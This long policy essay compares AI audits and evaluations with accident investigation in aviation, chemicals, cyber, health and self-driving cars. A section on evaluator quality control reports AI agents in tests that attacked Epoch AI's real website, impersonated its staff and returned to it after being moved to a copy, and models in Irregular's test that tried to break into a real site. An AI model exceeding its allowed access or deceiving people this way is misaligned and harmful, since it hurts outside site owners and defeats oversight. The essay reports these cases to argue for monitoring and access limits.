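A developer might do all this well and still cause trouble for its customers, because they build its models into larger systems. Suppose a hospital uses a commercial language model to summarize patient records, then feeds the summaries into a second system that predicts which patients are at risk. The developer releases a new version that writes shorter summaries and more often leaves out old diagnoses. The second system's predictions get worse, even though nobody has changed that system and the new model might score better on every test of summarization.

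To catch this, someone has to test the two systems together, which engineers call a system integration audit. Aerospace companies have done these audits since the 1960s. Davis, Martin and Moon review research on the AI equivalent in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (August 2026). They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits of how the parts of an AI system fit together or how a system fits its surroundings.

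The review describes a field at an early stage. About two thirds of the 58 documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Together, the 58 documents addressed 33 qualities, most often technical performance, and only a few addressed anything specific to integration. Six addressed compatibility, such as whether the software versions of connected parts matched. Five addressed completeness, such as whether the audit covered all the settings in which people would use the system. Only four addressed oversight, meaning whether it was clear who had the authority to decide.

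Davis and colleagues checked these audits against three conditions that aerospace audits meet: the auditor is independent, follows an established standard, and tests the whole system when the risk comes from the whole system. The AI audits met the last condition, because the reviewers had selected them for it, but mostly failed the other two. Nearly three quarters relied on people inside the organization, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

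Some audits also measured less than they claimed to. The review cites a study that was meant to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer but measured only how accurate the models were. Such a study would not detect errors that occur when a doctor misreads the result on the screen or trusts it too much.

Lack of access again causes much of the difficulty. The hospital can't see inside the commercial model, and the developer doesn't know how the hospital uses the summaries. Davis and colleagues found that the two sides rarely worked together to trace a fault along the whole chain, and only a quarter of the audits discussed outside suppliers' involvement. To show how weak a customer's position can be, they cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost its access to Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form.

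The review's search ended in November 2024 and drew mainly on academic databases, so it covers little of what companies have done since or what they do privately. It also left out ISO standards. But integration audits probably haven't become routine in two years, since even audits of single developers are so new.

In the meantime, hospitals and other customers could protect themselves with contracts that require notice before a model changes and a period in which the old version stays available. Before switching, they could run a fixed set of their own cases through their whole system with the new model. A developer with millions of customers can't test a new model in every customer's system, but it can give them time to run their own tests.

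### Evaluators need quality control too

Evaluators' own work can also go wrong, because they run complicated tests on powerful models. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks. They tried to get past the site's security and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory moved the test to a copy of the site, but the agents returned to the real one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events and says the agents accessed no private data.

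Both organizations published reports in November, although no law required it. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarizes them and notes that Trajectory described its own failures in detail. One was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. This was an ordinary lapse in quality control, much like the absence of Boeing's door-plug technicians, and requiring a named supervisor on duty for every test would make such gaps much less likely.

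Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the evaluation industry:

- Informed consent before a test.
- Active monitoring during the test.
- Full reporting afterward.

It is hard to get consent from everyone a test could affect. The developer whose model is under test can easily agree, but an agent with an open internet connection could reach millions of websites whose owners have not. To meet the standard, evaluators would have to decide in advance which outside systems an agent may reach and block the rest. Monitoring might have stopped the later events at Epoch if someone with the authority to end the test had been watching. Full reporting would not have prevented anything in this case, but it would help other evaluators avoid the same mistake.

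Neely's list of the three standards does not include technical limits on what an agent can reach. UK AISI tightened such limits after its own incident in August and also reconsidered how it designs its tests and test environments. Evaluators should add technical limits to Epoch's list, because a person watching a fast agent may notice a problem only after it has happened.

Evaluators also need more than one safeguard, since any single check can fail. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a cybersecurity test in which engineers gave the target an invented company name. Irregular normally checks that such names do not belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known website that used the name. Internet access was on, so in a handful of runs the models tried to get into the real site. Either a working name check or a working internet restriction would have protected the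 website's owner.

Neely argues that Trajectory and Epoch were each disciplined by the certainty that the other would publish, and thinks that reports like these will shape later regulation, as the records of ship and fire insurers did in earlier industries. Neely also concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect. Another limitation is that Epoch studies AI for a living, so it was unusually well placed to notice the agents and write about them, while the owner of a small shop's website might never have noticed them.

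In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which includes guidance for outside evaluators. Developers could act before regulation requires it by writing Epoch's three standards and limits on internet access into their contracts with evaluators, and refusing to supply models to anyone who doesn't follow them. The developer should not be the only one to judge whether an evaluator has broken these rules, since it could use a minor breach as an excuse to get rid of a critic.

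## How does aviation investigate accidents?

Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI could choose whether to publish what went wrong in their tests, but US airlines can't make that choice after a crash. Federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident and publish a report. Most proposals for an AI accident investigator use the NTSB as their model. The agency is small for its workload. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) proposes $145 million in funding and lists 412 staff in June 2025, to handle more than 1,300 new accidents a year across all forms of transport. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and they vote on the conclusions of major investigations.

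### Why the investigator is separate from the regulator

In 1926 Congress gave the job of investigating air accidents to the Commerce Department, which also regulated aviation. In 1967 it created the NTSB as an independent agency housed within the new Department of Transportation, and in 1974 it separated the two completely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022) explains that they were separated because the department has broad responsibility for running and regulating transport, so an accident may expose faults in the department's own work.

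The FAA, which is part of that department, has a double conflict of interest because it regulates the airlines and employs the air traffic controllers. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decisions, and 33 of its 50 recommendations went to the FAA. If the FAA had investigated the collision, its investigators would have had to reach those conclusions about their own employer.

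Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets other agencies take part in an NTSB investigation but not in the decision about probable cause. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs that an intentional crime caused the accident, the board must give priority to the FBI but can continue its own inquiry.

Annex 13 sets similar rules for the countries that belong to the international aviation convention. It makes prevention the purpose of an investigation and requires each country to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated can each send a representative, so investigators can get help from the people who know the aircraft best.

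The annex also protects sensitive evidence such as witness statements and cockpit recordings. A court or other authority has to weigh the benefit against the harm to future investigations before anyone uses this evidence for another purpose, such as a prosecution. Countries can opt out of particular rules by declaring a difference, so some protect this evidence less than the annex requires.

### From the first call to the final report

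The Washington collision happened at 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025. PSA Airlines flight 5342, from Wichita, was about to land at Reagan National Airport. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac River for its pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles. Its crew twice told the tower that they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. The two aircraft collided 278 feet above sea level, on a part of the helicopter route where the published maximum altitude was 200 feet.

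#### Notice and preservation

An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and after certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. It must also preserve the wreckage, the recorders and its own records until the board takes charge of them. Before then, people may move the wreckage only for urgent reasons, such as reaching the injured.

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls, and another for the sounds in the cockpit. The Black Hawk's voice recorder was essential because it captured what the crew could hear. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the board's chairwoman that includes the report's full analysis, compares that recording with what the controller said. The controller told the helicopter that the airliner was "circling" to another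 runway, but that word is missing from the helicopter's recording because of poor reception. Seconds before the collision, he told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. An investigator with only the tower's side of the conversation could easily have concluded that the crew ignored a clear order.

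Some evidence disappears quickly. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines jet that lost its door plug in 2024 kept only two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the blowout before anyone switched it off. After the Washington collision, the FAA took almost three and a half hours to decide that its controllers needed drug and alcohol tests, and by then they had gone home. It tested them for drugs about 18 to 20 hours after the accident and never tested them for alcohol. The board found no sign that any of them was impaired, but it could not rule out alcohol as firmly as it should have been able to.

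#### The party system

The NTSB doesn't employ an expert on every engine and cockpit display, so it invites organizations whose staff or products were involved to become "parties" and supply specialists. These specialists work in groups under the board's direction. In this case the parties included the airline, the engine maker GE Aerospace, the helicopter maker Sikorsky, the FAA, the Army, and the unions for controllers, pilots and flight attendants, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. In *Preventing the Next Tragedy*, written for the pilots' union, Francis (2026) counts 13 investigative groups, covering subjects from aircraft systems to human performance.

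Parties help establish the facts and can propose conclusions, but they don't take part in the board's analysis or vote. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and they may not release information without permission. In 2024, Boeing lost access to the board's information on the door-plug investigation after it discussed the case with reporters.

The system's obvious weakness is that the best expert on a part often works for the company that made it, which may soon have to defend the part in court. In a study the board commissioned in the late 1990s, the research organization RAND warned about this conflict and urged the board to use more outside experts. The system limits the damage by including rivals in the same investigation. The pilots' union has good reason to object if the airline blames the pilots, and the controllers' union will scrutinize anything the FAA says about the tower. This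 works less well when all the parties would prefer the same answer.

#### Docket, cause and recommendations

Before it announces its conclusions, the board opens a public docket with the factual evidence, such as interview transcripts, test results and recorder data. The docket for the collision has more than 19,000 pages (NTSB, 2026). Outsiders can use it to check the board's reasoning, which is much harder with METR's partly redacted assessments. The board also held three days of public hearings in the summer of 2025, where it questioned witnesses from the FAA and the Army.

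The staff then draft an analysis, and the members debate it and vote in public. They voted on January 27, 2026, and adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The probable cause is the board's best explanation based on the evidence, and it carries no legal penalty. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives a broad probable cause. It starts with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review that route or act on earlier recommendations. It also faults the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It turns last to the helicopter crew, the overloaded tower team and the Army, which had not made its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

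The investigators also ruled out some apparent causes. For instance, the board found that the lack of a position broadcast from the helicopter had not contributed to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter anyway and the airliner had no equipment to receive the broadcast.

Annex 13 recommends publishing an accident's final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). The NTSB published the final report in this case after almost 13 months, but its major aviation reports took 19 months on average between 2016 and 2020. An AI developer may replace its main model several times before such a report appears.

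The board can make recommendations before its final report if it finds an urgent danger. Six weeks after the collision, NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* asked the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever planes were using the runway in question and to find an alternative route. Three days later, the FAA removed that section from its charts altogether.

### What the board cannot do

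The NTSB cannot make rules, fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It has issued 15,555 recommendations since 1967, and recipients decide whether to follow them. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board has reported in past years that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That is a good record, though the rate gives a revised training manual the same weight as an expensive new device in every cockpit.

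The board's most important recommendation in this case was to require ADS-B In, which it had first recommended in about 2008. ADS-B In receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast using ADS-B Out, and can warn the crew. The US has required ADS-B Out in busy airspace since 2020 but has never required ADS-B In. In November 2024, about two months before the collision, the FAA declined to require more ADS-B equipment, which the board had urged for small passenger aircraft such as those used for air tours. In the board's simulation, a system with ADS-B In would have given the airline crew their first warning 59 seconds before impact and indicated where to look. The actual warning, "Traffic, traffic", came about 20 seconds before impact.

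The board can issue subpoenas, but it still depends a good deal on cooperation. Homendy testified that the FAA failed many times to hand over information, even after agreeing to. An AI developer could also fail to hand over information, and an investigator might have more trouble noticing what was missing.

US law also bars both sides in a lawsuit for damages from using any part of the board's report as evidence. Under the board's regulations, this covers the report with the analysis and probable cause, but not the investigators' factual reports. A victim's lawyer can therefore use the measurements in the docket but has to hire experts to argue about the cause. Investigators may testify about facts they observed but not give opinions. These limits stop an investigation from turning into a rehearsal for the trial, but the parties still have an interest in the outcome because lawyers on both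 sides read the docket closely.

### Confidential reports to NASA

Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that did no harm, so that it can prevent accidents as well as investigate them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

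The FAA set up a reporting program the following year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, because it had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use its Aviation Safety Reporting System. An analyst reads each report and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the reporter's name and other identifying details, and adds many of the reports to a public database.

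The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish her, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it will waive the fine or suspension on these conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the past five years.
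- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Even then, the FAA can put the violation on her record. The protection also doesn't stop her employer from disciplining her or a victim from suing.

The immunity is narrow because pilots could easily abuse a broader one. A pilot who deliberately flew too low over a friend's house could file a form and escape the penalty, and the FAA would lose its main way of removing dangerous pilots. The immunity still covers most honest mistakes. When nobody else noticed a mistake, confidentiality matters more than immunity, because the FAA would learn of the mistake only through the pilot's report.

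Voluntary reports are a poor way to count events. Pilots in one airline reporting program described about 18 close calls a year between helicopters and airplanes near Reagan National. Radar data showed about 67 a year within 500 feet on just two helicopter routes. The two figures don't cover exactly the same events or years, but many encounters clearly went unreported in that program.

Fear of punishment is only one reason people don't report safety problems. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation, and one safety specialist refused to speak until her retirement was final. In the Army unit involved, pilots said they felt free to raise concerns, but they submitted no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Research on other pilots suggests that many don't report because it takes effort and they doubt anything will change.

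### Over 15,000 warnings

The FAA had plenty of data on the danger near Reagan National before the collision. Michigan Public (2025) reports 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial airplanes and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024, in 944,179 commercial operations. That is about 13 a day, or one for every 62 takeoffs and landings. In most of them, the aircraft were up to a nautical mile apart, which can be safe if the pilots see each other. But in 85 of them, about one every two weeks, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

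Several organizations held pieces of the evidence, as Homendy's testimony shows.

| Source of warning | What it showed | What happened before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| FAA system that flags risky encounters | 390 a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude | Nobody actively monitored the distances |
| FAA radar archive | 5.6 a month within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA did not use it to track close encounters |
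| Alarms in airliners that tell pilots to climb or descend | About 15 a month within ten nautical miles of the airport | Helicopter operators mostly did not know they had triggered them |
| Reports by airline pilots | About 18 close calls a year | The airline reviewed its own pilots' reports but lacked the FAA's distance data |
| Army flight data | Nothing, because the Army did not collect it | The Army did not know how often its helicopters flew too high |
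| Tower controllers' working group | A dangerous crossing on the helicopter route | FAA management did not adopt proposals to move the route |

The controllers first proposed moving the route after a near miss in almost the same place in 2013. They later asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused because "hotspots" was a term for hazards on the ground.

The route was unsafe even for a pilot who followed the rules. A helicopter at its maximum altitude of 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal approach to runway 33. The FAA was supposed to review such routes every year, but it could not show investigators any record that it had.

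FAA staff reviewed some of the automatic reports individually. From June 2022 to May 2025 the system produced 874 reports for the area, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Two aircraft may legally pass very close if one pilot has said he can see the other aircraft, so a reviewer could find every encounter compliant and miss the danger. AI auditors who check only whether a developer followed its safety framework could make the same mistake.

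Years without a collision had probably made the route look safer than it was. One retired airline pilot told the Associated Press that crossing paths with helicopters there had "worked successfully for decades" (Funk and Seewer, 2025, *NTSB recommends ban on some helicopter flights near Washington airport*). But a clean record is weak evidence about rare events, as with the auditor's sample of agent runs. Even after thirty years without a collision, a rate of nearly one a decade cannot be ruled out at 95% confidence.

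False alarms made matters worse. The tower's conflict alert can be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. An earlier study estimated that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts. The alert also sounds the same whether two aircraft are about to collide or are already moving apart. When it went off for the last time, the controller took about six seconds to respond, partly because he was talking to another helicopter's crew.

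### The dispute over the law

Because the board can't require ADS-B In and the FAA had not done so, Congress took up the question. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, before the investigation was complete, as the Senate Commerce Committee notes. It would have required ADS-B In on aircraft that already had to carry ADS-B Out. House leaders introduced a different bill, the ALERT Act.

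On February 26, 2026, the board said that it could not support the ALERT Act as introduced because many key provisions fell short of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. It also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and the recommendations. Tim LeBaron, who heads its aviation office, accused unnamed people of trying to "water-down" the recommendations.

House leaders then worked with the board on a new text. A month later, NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said that the actions in the revised bill would, once completed, address the board's recommendations. Sam Graves, the House committee's chairman, said the bill covered all 50 of them (AIN, 2026). The House passed it, but the two chambers still had to agree on one bill. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in July the board was again urging them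 to do so.

The military was the last major obstacle. An agreement on November 17 settled the civilian rules but left the military ones open (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). On December 7 the four committees involved announced a final agreement, again under the name ROTOR Act, which both chambers still had to vote on. It requires ADS-B In and narrows the exception that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position. Routine and proficiency flights will no longer qualify (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026), so the Black Hawk's evaluation flight would presumably have lost its exemption. High-security missions remain exempt (Newsday, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026).

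This episode suggests that the board has little power but does have influence. It could not impose the requirement itself and waited some 18 years for it, and the final push came from 67 deaths and a determined campaign by the victims' families. Yet lawmakers rewrote a bill within a month of the board publicly objecting to it. The board has no vote and no power to punish lawmakers, but if they had ignored it, they would have had to explain why they knew better than the people who had spent a year on the evidence.

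### How much credit does investigation deserve?

Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that an airline passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The NTSB says many safety features in today's vehicles began with its recommendations, but it has an interest in saying so, and a list of successes does not show how many would have happened anyway.

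Over the same period, engines also became more reliable, simulators let crews practice emergencies safely, and weather forecasts got better. Airlines began to analyze data from ordinary flights, which can reveal a hazard before it causes an accident. The risk also kept falling in the years when the FAA did not act on the recommendation for ADS-B In.

It is hard even to define investigation's share of the credit. Ground-proximity alarms, which warn pilots that they are about to fly into terrain, became mandatory on US airliners after the 1974 TWA crash and others like it. Engineers had invented the alarm, investigators had shown why it was needed, and the FAA had the power to require it. If the alarms would not have reached most cockpits without all three contributions, each group could claim full credit, and the shares would add up to 300%.

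Nobody has measured how much accident investigation improves safety with an experiment like the one on Gujarat's auditors. Comparing countries would not isolate its effect either, because those with strong investigators usually also have strong regulators, newer aircraft and richer airlines. The evidence comes mainly from particular accidents where a finding can be traced to a change in equipment, training or rules. These cases are numerous enough to make it very likely that investigation has saved many lives, but they don't show what fraction of the improvement in safety it explains.

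Investigators of the Washington collision explained the radio failures and altimeter errors, which nobody could have worked out from the encounter data alone. But controllers had identified the dangerous crossing more than a decade earlier, and the FAA restricted helicopter flights there right after the crash, before the board had recommended anything. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the earlier data "wasn't effectively analyzed". A better investigator could not have fixed that before January 2025, because there had been no accident to investigate, so someone at the FAA would have had to treat the near misses as seriously as a crash.

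## Which investigators outside aviation come closest to the AI case?

A plane crash is hard to hide and leaves wreckage to examine, but an AI failure may leave only logs on the developer's servers. Four kinds of inquiry outside aviation have faced conditions closer to those of an AI failure. The US Cyber Safety Review Board looked into failures at software companies, and the US Chemical Safety Board investigates private plants that regulators also inspect. England's health safety investigator relies heavily on what staff are willing to admit. The NTSB, better known for air crashes, has investigated cars that were driving themselves.

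### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, as a loose equivalent of the NTSB for cyberattacks. The board had neither subpoena power nor its own budget, because a president cannot grant either without Congress. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and had no full-time staff. ProPublica reports that its 15 members were unpaid, with eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector.

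The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known inquiry concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. They used a stolen signing key, a secret code that Microsoft used to vouch for people logging in. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021, and that a separate flaw let this key, meant for consumer accounts, open government accounts too.

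The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. The Commerce Department had no such license, so it could not look back at what the hackers had done. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the theft had happened. The necessary logs did not exist, so a subpoena would not have helped.

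In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft, then found it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It admitted the error to the board in November but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions. At one point it told the board that describing its plans for a correction would reveal privileged legal advice. The board still thanked Microsoft for its "full cooperation".

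The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Of its 25 recommendations, 16 applied to Microsoft. Smith (2024), in *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and was acting on all 16. Microsoft also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. This is the company's own account, but the response is still impressive given that the board's 15 volunteers had no power to force Microsoft to act, though Microsoft also had many government customers to reassure.

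The board was much weaker at choosing its cases. Biden had told it to start with SolarWinds, a Russian attack on government agencies that exploited a flaw Microsoft had long known about, but it never reviewed the attack. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that a board made up mostly of federal officials did not want to document the government's negligence. The department said that others had already studied the attack closely. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, said the selection process "appears non-existent", according to MeriTalk.

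Membership was another difficulty, because people who understand large software companies often work for their competitors. Six members, including a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft review. Smith still complained that competitors were on the board.

*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) recommends giving the board limited power to compel evidence and adding temporary voting members for particular cases. Greene helped design the board and later served on it. Its last review concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecom companies that was still going on during the review. Companies worried that the federal agency helping them respond would pass their information to the board, and were more comfortable talking to the FBI. AI developers would probably have the same worry if one agency both helped them in an emergency and supplied evidence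 to an investigator.

The board never finished that review. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). In November 2026 Rosenzweig (2026) lamented in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that there was still no board to investigate a run of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and two federal agencies. That month lawmakers proposed a new board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). An AI investigator that exists only by executive order could disappear just as quickly.

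### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, and the board began work in 1998. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The board can enter plants, demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but it cannot issue fines or write rules. Those powers belong to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which often investigate the same accidents for violations.

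Legal powers do not guarantee quick answers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, its owner, Transocean, resisted subpoenas from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, arguing that the board had no authority over the rig. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the board finished its report in 2016. An AI developer could bring a similar challenge over a model it trained in one country and ran in another, so the law should clearly define an investigator's jurisdiction.

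The board had more success with BP. In 2005 an explosion at the company's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Less than five months later, the board urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its US refineries, and BP did. The board's final report found that managers had been too reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, such as falls, which is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The oil industry's main trade association later wrote standards for tracking that risk and for where to put temporary offices like the ones the victims had been working in. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged its safety by how many harmful requests its chatbot refuses while its agents take risks elsewhere.

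Regulators have sometimes been slower to act than companies. The board has called for equipment that lets workers shut off a leak from a safe distance, after gaps in such equipment contributed to three disasters in 2019. Its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA were still open after more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). According to The Spokesman-Review, other recommendations have influenced both agencies' rules.

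The board has also struggled to keep up with its work. It had only one member for much of 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 it had a backlog of 17 investigations, which it cleared by the end of 2023. Until 2020 it had no rule requiring companies to report accidents to it, although Congress had told it to write one 30 years earlier. Companies now have eight hours to report an accident.

The Chemical Safety Board's funding is under constant threat. The Trump administration argues that the board duplicates work the EPA and OSHA can do (Control Global's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025)). That is partly true, but those agencies, like the FAA, would have to judge their own rules. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that Congress rejected all of the administration's earlier attempts to close the board and approved $14 million for it in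 January 2026. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* then repeated the president's proposal to give it no funding.

In May 2026 a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board led the investigation, but OPB (2026) reported that its money might run out before it finished. Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog* describes opposition to the plan to close the board from professionals in the industry it investigates.

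### England's "safe space"

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients across England. It started work in October 2023 under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, replacing an earlier body with weaker powers. The health secretary appoints its chair and other non-executive directors, and professional investigators do the casework.

HSSIB can compel people to cooperate, but a legal protection called the safe space restricts disclosure of their evidence. If a nurse admits that she skipped a check because her ward was short of staff, HSSIB cannot pass her statement to her employer or to the body that licenses nurses, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it commits an offense. HSSIB's *How we investigate* says that its reports do not assign blame and that courts usually cannot use them as evidence. HSSIB may still publish protected evidence if it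 decides that the benefit to patients outweighs the harm to investigations, including the risk of deterring future witnesses.

HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists exceptions for disclosures about safety risks, disclosures for investigations or criminal cases, and those that the High Court orders. The safe space also covers only what HSSIB holds, so the police or a family's lawyer can still seek the original medical records from the hospital.

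While Parliament was considering the plan, patients' groups objected that it could hide the truth from the people most entitled to it. A bereaved family might learn that an investigator had interviewed the staff who treated their relative, but not what the staff had said. Campaigners also feared that the plan would undermine the duty of candor, which requires hospitals to tell patients when their care has gone seriously wrong.

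Hospitals wanted stronger protection. An early version would have given coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, access to the protected evidence. NHS Providers, which represents hospitals and other health services, campaigned successfully to remove the coroners' access and opposed access for the ombudsman who handles patients' complaints.

The families' objection did affect maternity cases. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, the safe space made HSSIB unsuitable for investigating deaths of mothers and babies or severe brain injuries at birth, so a separate program took over those investigations. AI may need a similar division. An investigator could protect what engineers say in an inquiry into a fault that affects many products, while the developer keeps a separate duty to tell injured people what happened to them.

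HSSIB's predecessor had some success even without this legal protection. It investigated the death of a three-year-old girl who had swallowed a coin-shaped battery without doctors suspecting it. Its 2019 report addressed the product as well as the medical care, and in 2021 Britain's standards body published a specification for safer batteries and packaging. The case is good evidence for investigation without blame, but not for the safe space, which did not yet have the force of law.

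Staff may also come to trust the safe space less. In 2025 a review for the government recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, and ministers agreed. The law could still keep evidence from the regulator's inspectors, but staff would have to trust that it did.

### Cars under automated control

The NTSB can choose which road crashes to investigate. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary.

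Uber's data let investigators reconstruct what the software had done. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded the history of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The company had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving and, to avoid false alarms, had added a one-second delay before that software could brake hard.

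The operator was watching a video on her phone, and the NTSB gave her inattention as the immediate cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works, a tendency known as automation complacency, and Uber had made this worse by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. If the NTSB had blamed only the operator, Uber could have replaced her and kept the same system. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

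By the time the NTSB reported in 2019, Uber had put a second operator back in its cars and switched the cars' original emergency braking back on. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to make developers submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. NHTSA kept those assessments voluntary in the years that followed.

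Tesla was a more difficult subject. Investigators of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 needed the company's help to read the car's data, because no commercial tool could do it. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from another investigation for publishing information about the crash without permission. By early 2020 Tesla had not formally answered recommendations from 2017, although the other five carmakers that received them had. An AI investigator that relied on a developer's software to read the developer's logs would be in a similarly weak position.

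The NTSB's latest major findings on driver assistance came in March 2026 and concerned BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. In two fatal crashes in 2024, cars using BlueCruise failed to stop for stationary vehicles, and NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers had relied on the system too much. Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, said Ford's updated version would not have prevented the crashes, according to Shepardson. Ford promised to give the NTSB's recommendations "serious consideration" (Fortune, 2026).

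The NTSB also found that federal rules did not require these cars to record the necessary data, and that manufacturers did not always know when their systems had been involved in a crash. It therefore asked NHTSA to require new cars with such systems to notify the manufacturer automatically after a serious crash. An AI developer may know even less about what happens after a customer builds its model into another product, so automatic notice would be worth copying.

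### What went with cooperation, and what with results?

| Investigator | Legal basis | Power to compel evidence | What happened to its recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | No | Microsoft said it was acting on all 16 that applied to it |
| Chemical Safety Board | Act of Congress | Yes | BP set up a safety panel; regulators left the advice on remote shutoffs open |
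| England's health investigator | Act of Parliament since 2023 | Yes, since 2023 | Its predecessor's battery inquiry led to a new product specification |
| NTSB, automated driving | Act of Congress | Yes | Uber changed its testing; NHTSA kept safety assessments voluntary |

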